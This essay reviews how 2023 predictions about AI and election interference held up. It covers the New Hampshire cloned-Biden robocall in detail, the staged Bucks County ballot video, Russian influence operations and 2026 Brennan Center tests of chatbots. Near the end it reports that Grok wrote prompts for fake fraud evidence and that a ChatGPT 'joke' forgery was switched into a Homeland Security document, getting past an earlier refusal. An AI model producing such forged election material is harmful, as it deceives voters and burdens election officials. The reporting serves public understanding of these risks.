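Wisconsin's label rule would almost certainly not stop an anonymous robocall that uses a county clerk's cloned voice to give the wrong polling hours. The rule applies only if someone paid for the call with a political contribution or disbursement, and a lone hoaxer may not have. The call also doesn't urge a vote for anyone. A prosecutor could argue that it is issue advocacy because the caller wants to influence the result, but polling hours are hardly a "political or social issue". Even if the law did apply, the state would have to find the caller, and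 someone trying to trick voters out of voting won't add a label to avoid a $1,000 penalty.

According to R Street's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* (2024), twenty states had laws on AI-generated election misinformation by October 2024. Almost all of these laws had the same gap, protecting candidates without covering fakes about the election process. California's AB 2839 was the exception, but it was on hold by then.

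A narrower law that prohibits only messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures might do better. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit such messages. The law could cover the fake clerk whether or not the caller used AI, without restricting parody of candidates. *The Shortlist* makes a similar point, that American law already forbids interference with the right to vote, but Protect Democracy used it to justify rules for AI companies. Its article on Wisconsin doesn't mention fakes about when or where to vote.

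## What happened in 2024, and which predictions held?

Protect Democracy correctly predicted that generative AI would not bring new kinds of interference to the 2024 election. There is little evidence that AI made existing kinds noticeably worse. The group's most developed scenario, a robocall in a cloned voice, came true in New Hampshire less than three months after the analysis appeared. But a widely shared video of someone tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, was staged with an actor and without AI.

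| Prediction from November 2023 | What happened in 2024 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will worsen old threats without creating new kinds | The prominent cases followed older methods, with little sign of a large rise in harm | Partly borne out |
| Robocalls will mislead voters with cloned voices | A fake Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary | Borne out |
| Altered video will suggest ballot fraud | The Bucks County video did so without AI | Partly borne out |
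| Foreign states will use AI content | Copycat news sites ran stories that appeared to be AI-written, while a Russian network also hired actors | Partly borne out |
| People will dismiss real evidence as fake | Trump called a real photo of a Harris crowd AI-made | Borne out as a tactic, effect unknown |
| AI will strengthen harassment of election officials | Threats were common, but AI's part in them is unclear | Unsettled |
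| AI will multiply public records requests | Requests surged, but the surge began before ChatGPT | Unsettled |
| Forged tallies will disrupt the aftermath | The losing presidential candidate conceded the next day | Barely tested |

### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a call from what sounded like President Biden. The voice urged them to "save your vote for the November election", falsely implying that people who voted in the primary couldn't vote again in November.

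Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had ordered the calls. He had worked for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination. Phillips's campaign denied any involvement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone services, used emails, texts and payment records to reconstruct how the robocall was made in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). On the Friday, Kramer asked a company called Voice Broadcasting to place about 25,000 robocalls on Sunday night. At 8:57 on Saturday morning, he emailed a script to a street magician in New Orleans who knew how to use AI tools. The magician made two versions of the audio with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and sent them back at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.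 Kramer told investigators he included the word "malarkey" because it was Biden's catchphrase.

Kramer also chose the caller ID carefully. Biden wasn't on the ballot, and a political committee was asking Democrats to write in his name. Kramer found the committee's treasurer, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, in campaign finance filings and had the calls display the treasurer's number. He explained that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. Voice Broadcasting then added a line telling recipients to call that number to opt out of future calls, so their complaints would go to someone campaigning for Biden.

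Early estimates of the robocalls' reach were too high or very imprecise. HuffPost reported that New Hampshire's attorney general gave a range of 5,000 to 25,000 people, and New Hampshire Public Radio's *NH attorney general, FCC trace AI robocalls impersonating Biden* (2024) put it at roughly 20,000. Company records later showed 9,581 calls, the last at 7:12 that evening. Some will have gone to answering machines or to people who hung up.

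Nobody knows how many voters stayed at home because of the call. Biden won the primary on write-in votes. Three recipients who later sued had all recognised the fake and voted anyway, but people who sue over a robocall are not typical. In an essay on 2024's deepfakes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the call fooled many people, because recipients would have had to believe that the president was phoning them personally. That seems too strong, since campaigns often send recorded messages from well-known politicians and a listener only had to believe that Biden had recorded one.

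Officials responded quickly. The former party chair complained to the attorney general's office at 9:11 on Monday morning. By the end of the day, the state had announced an investigation and the White House had confirmed that the call was fake, so the correction was public before the polls opened. The state had identified the source by 6 February, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Two days later, the FCC confirmed that existing restrictions on "artificial" voices in phone calls cover AI-generated ones.

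This offers county clerks only limited reassurance, because the call imitated President Biden and displayed a party veteran's phone number. Kramer told investigators that he had picked that person partly for their media contacts. Protect Democracy had imagined a fake of a trusted local leader's voice. If such a call went to a few hundred homes, the White House would not issue a denial, and the call might take much longer to reach anyone who could expose it.

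### What happened to Kramer

In May 2024, New Hampshire charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour. He went to trial in June 2025 on 11 counts of each. Kramer admitted arranging the calls but testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and called it "my one good deed this year". According to Insurance Journal (2025), he also argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll. The Democratic National Committee had moved New Hampshire from its traditional place in the calendar, but the state had voted early anyway. The jury acquitted him on all counts. The jurors' reasons can't be inferred from the verdict, so it is a poor guide to how a similar case would go in an ordinary election.

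The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using a false caller ID. He would have broken the same rule if he had used a human impersonator instead of AI. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, had already agreed to pay $1 million.

The League of Women Voters and the three voters brought a separate civil case. Lingo and the other two companies settled. Kramer never responded, and in November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from similar conduct nationwide. He said he would pay neither the voters nor the FCC.

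The ruling is a weak precedent, although the League called it a "critical" one. Because Kramer didn't defend himself, the court treated the plaintiffs' factual claims as true. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate judge also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that forbids intimidating voters. Other courts disagree about whether they can.

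The legal record supports Protect Democracy's view that AI amplifies old threats. The civil claims relied on existing laws about voter intimidation, recorded calls and false caller information, and did not need a new rule on political deepfakes. Phone companies, which *The Shortlist* had left out, were the easiest parties to penalise.

### The Bucks County video

On 24 October 2024, a video spread on X showing a person opening what looked like mail ballots from Bucks County. The person cursed Trump and tore up the ballots marked for him, then put those marked for Kamala Harris back in their envelopes. Protect Democracy had asked its readers to imagine the 2019 Kentucky hoax with pictures added, and the video was close to that.

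Forensic experts concluded that AI hadn't produced the video that purported to show an election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county. In *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county* (Tuquero, 2024), Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, said that it had no telltale signs of AI generation and that he suspected somebody had "simply staged" it. Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo knew of no publicly available model that could make such believable hand movements. Lyu's argument is weaker now because video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, and a hoaxer today might not need an actor.

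Local officials and police debunked the video within three hours, according to WHYY's *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being destroyed* (2024). The envelopes in the video were glossy instead of matte like the county's, their green was too dark, and none had a voter's return address. Pennsylvania also doesn't let officials start processing mail ballots until 7 a.m. on Election Day, which was still 12 days away.

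Most of these mistakes came from not knowing the county's stationery or the state's election law. More realistic footage wouldn't have corrected them. The pictures gave officials something to check, and pictures might have done the same in Kentucky.

Bucks County also had allies in the local Republican committee, which called the video disinformation, and even in America PAC, the pro-Trump group that Elon Musk founded, which denounced it. The X user who had popularised the video deleted the post. In Kentucky the losing governor was claiming fraud himself, so a similar video released that week would have met a much less united response. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud* reports that, despite the quick response, the Bucks County fake and a second video about Georgia drew hundreds of thousands of views on X.

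### Foreign operations used actors as well as AI

The day after the Bucks County video appeared, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and CISA attributed it to Russia (ODNI, 2024). Researchers had already linked it to a network they call Storm-1516. The network is known for staging videos and spreading them through online influencers and sham news outlets, Michigan Public (2024) reported. Darren Linvill, who studies it at Clemson University, told Tuquero that it routinely hires actors from the immigrant community in St Petersburg.

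The Georgia video showed people who claimed to be Haitian immigrants voting illegally in several counties. The three agencies attributed this video to Russia too, in a second statement (ODNI, 2024). PolitiFact reported that another false video on Election Day claimed Harris supporters had assaulted a Trump voter at a Wisconsin polling place. It described Storm-1516's methods as "old tactics".

In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, a review for the Brennan Center, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) report that foreign adversaries built copycat news sites and filled them with fake stories that appeared to be AI-generated. These sites fit Protect Democracy's prediction about scale better than its prediction about quality, because software could fill a sham website cheaply, but the Bucks County video still relied on a human performance.

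### Trump and the Harris crowd

In August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd that met her plane at Detroit's airport, but thousands of people had been there. His claim was an example of the liar's dividend, much as Protect Democracy had described it.

Trump's claim was easy to disprove because many people had watched and filmed the same event. But if a candidate says that footage from a counting room is fake, the only other recording may come from another of the election office's own cameras. Trump's claim may not have changed many minds, since his supporters might have dismissed the photograph even if he hadn't mentioned AI. Still, even Kapoor and Narayanan, who think fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated, consider the liar's dividend a real danger of the technology.

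### What Protect Democracy itself stressed by October

By the last weeks of the campaign, the group was writing mainly about people who would lie, sue or refuse to certify results. In *Deceive, Disrupt, Deny*, Rodriguez and colleagues describe false claims about noncitizen voters, more than 100 Republican lawsuits and county officials who might refuse to certify the count. They blame threats to election officials on conspiracy theories that name particular officials, who then face a wave of abuse. Their section on these threats doesn't mention AI.

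The guide says more than a third of local election officials had experienced threats, harassment or abuse in recent years. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center said in 2026 that its regular polls consistently put the figure around 30%. That steady share doesn't suggest that AI led to many more officials being targeted, though the number of messages each one gets could have increased. Norden thinks AI plays some part by lending support to the false theories behind the threats.

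Rodriguez and colleagues wrote only that AI "may make it easier to file even more" records requests in 2024, and they gave no example of an AI-written request. They report increases of as much as 700% since 2020, in a surge that began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. AI-written requests would be hard to count because clerks can't reliably tell whether a person or a chatbot drafted a letter.

The clearest case of software creating work for election offices was EagleAI, a record-matching program. The guide's first tactic is the mass challenge, in which activists dispute the registrations of thousands of voters at once, and it lists EagleAI as one of their tools. The program compares voter lists with public records such as obituaries and prepares challenge forms in a few clicks, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). It falls outside the group's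 2023 analysis, which covered generative AI, but it creates the kind of burden the group warned about there. Here too, the tactic predated the software. Before the 2022 election, a handful of activists in Georgia had challenged close to 100,000 registrations with much simpler methods.

Schneidman, who wrote *The Shortlist*, appeared on Tech Policy Press' podcast episode *Are Platforms Prepared for the Post-Election Period?* (2024) three days before the vote. The episode's published summary lists Musk's false claims about the election and threats to election workers among the topics, but not AI. This emphasis is consistent with the 2023 analysis's advice to keep AI in perspective.

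### What the post-election counts found

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases that Wired magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They judged whether the maker of each deepfake intended to deceive anyone. They then estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

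Half of the cases, 39, weren't deceptive. In one, a California candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to speak to voters. Of the other 39, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts to deceive people about politics. A forger could have made something similar to any of the deceptive items for a few hundred dollars at most. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a count by the News Literacy Project, which found that misinformation about the US election used "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing, seven times as often as AI. One example of a cheap fake is a clip of Harris slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words.

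The numbers are good evidence that the flood of deepfakes many people feared did not happen. They are weaker evidence about the harms an election office might face, because Wired could include only cases that somebody had noticed and reported, and a call to forty voters in a cloned voice could easily escape notice. The cost comparison also leaves out time. Kramer had his fake Biden audio 76 minutes after sending the script, on a Saturday morning, and would have struggled to find and record a good impersonator that quickly.

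Panditharatne and colleagues similarly concluded that the worst predictions didn't come true and that it would be "a stretch" to say that AI transformed the election. Their overview lists types of AI use without counting them, including the foreign news sites, misleading campaign ads, and activists' use of AI to support voter suppression. They add that some uses may come to light only months or years later.

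Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* cites the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, which found no significant evidence that AI altered election results. That supports Protect Democracy's decision to play down the October surprise. It is little help in judging the group's main prediction, because a hoax can take up a week of an election office's time without changing who wins. None of these studies compares the amount of harm in 2024 with that in 2020, as a proper test of "noticeably worse" would have to.

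The period after the vote tested the predictions least. Harris conceded the presidential race the day after the election, so she was not disputing the result and had no use for forged tallies.

### Before the 2026 midterms

By August 2026, three months before the midterm elections, AI tools were much better and far more people were using them. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Norden described the Brennan Center's latest tests to Hendrix (2026). His team posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and questioned the major chatbots repeatedly. He was surprised that every chatbot disputed every theory. But a third of the answers contained a factual error, which is a serious problem for anyone asking where to vote.

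The team then tried to make false evidence of fraud. Most chatbots refused to write a batch of 100 prompts for fake images and documents, but xAI's Grok complied. Every AI tool that received the prompts produced some deceptive material, often very convincing. In one test, ChatGPT declined to forge a federal document about a cover-up of election fraud but offered a joke version from the "Department of Hypothetical Security". A different ChatGPT model then changed the name to the Department of Homeland Security within a second. Events in 2024 had barely tested the prediction about forged documents, but such documents had become very easy to produce.

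The chatbots were also bad at recognising fakes, and sometimes described images they had generated as real photographs. Google's Gemini improved after it began reading the metadata that a new California law requires in AI-generated images.

These tests can't show whether anyone used such fakes against election offices in November 2026, or whether cheap fakes still outnumbered them. Norden expected the same false claims as before, about mail ballots, stuffed ballot boxes and votes that appear after the polls close. He was more worried about the loss of CISA's support, and said many officials no longer trusted the federal government enough to accept its help if it were offered again.
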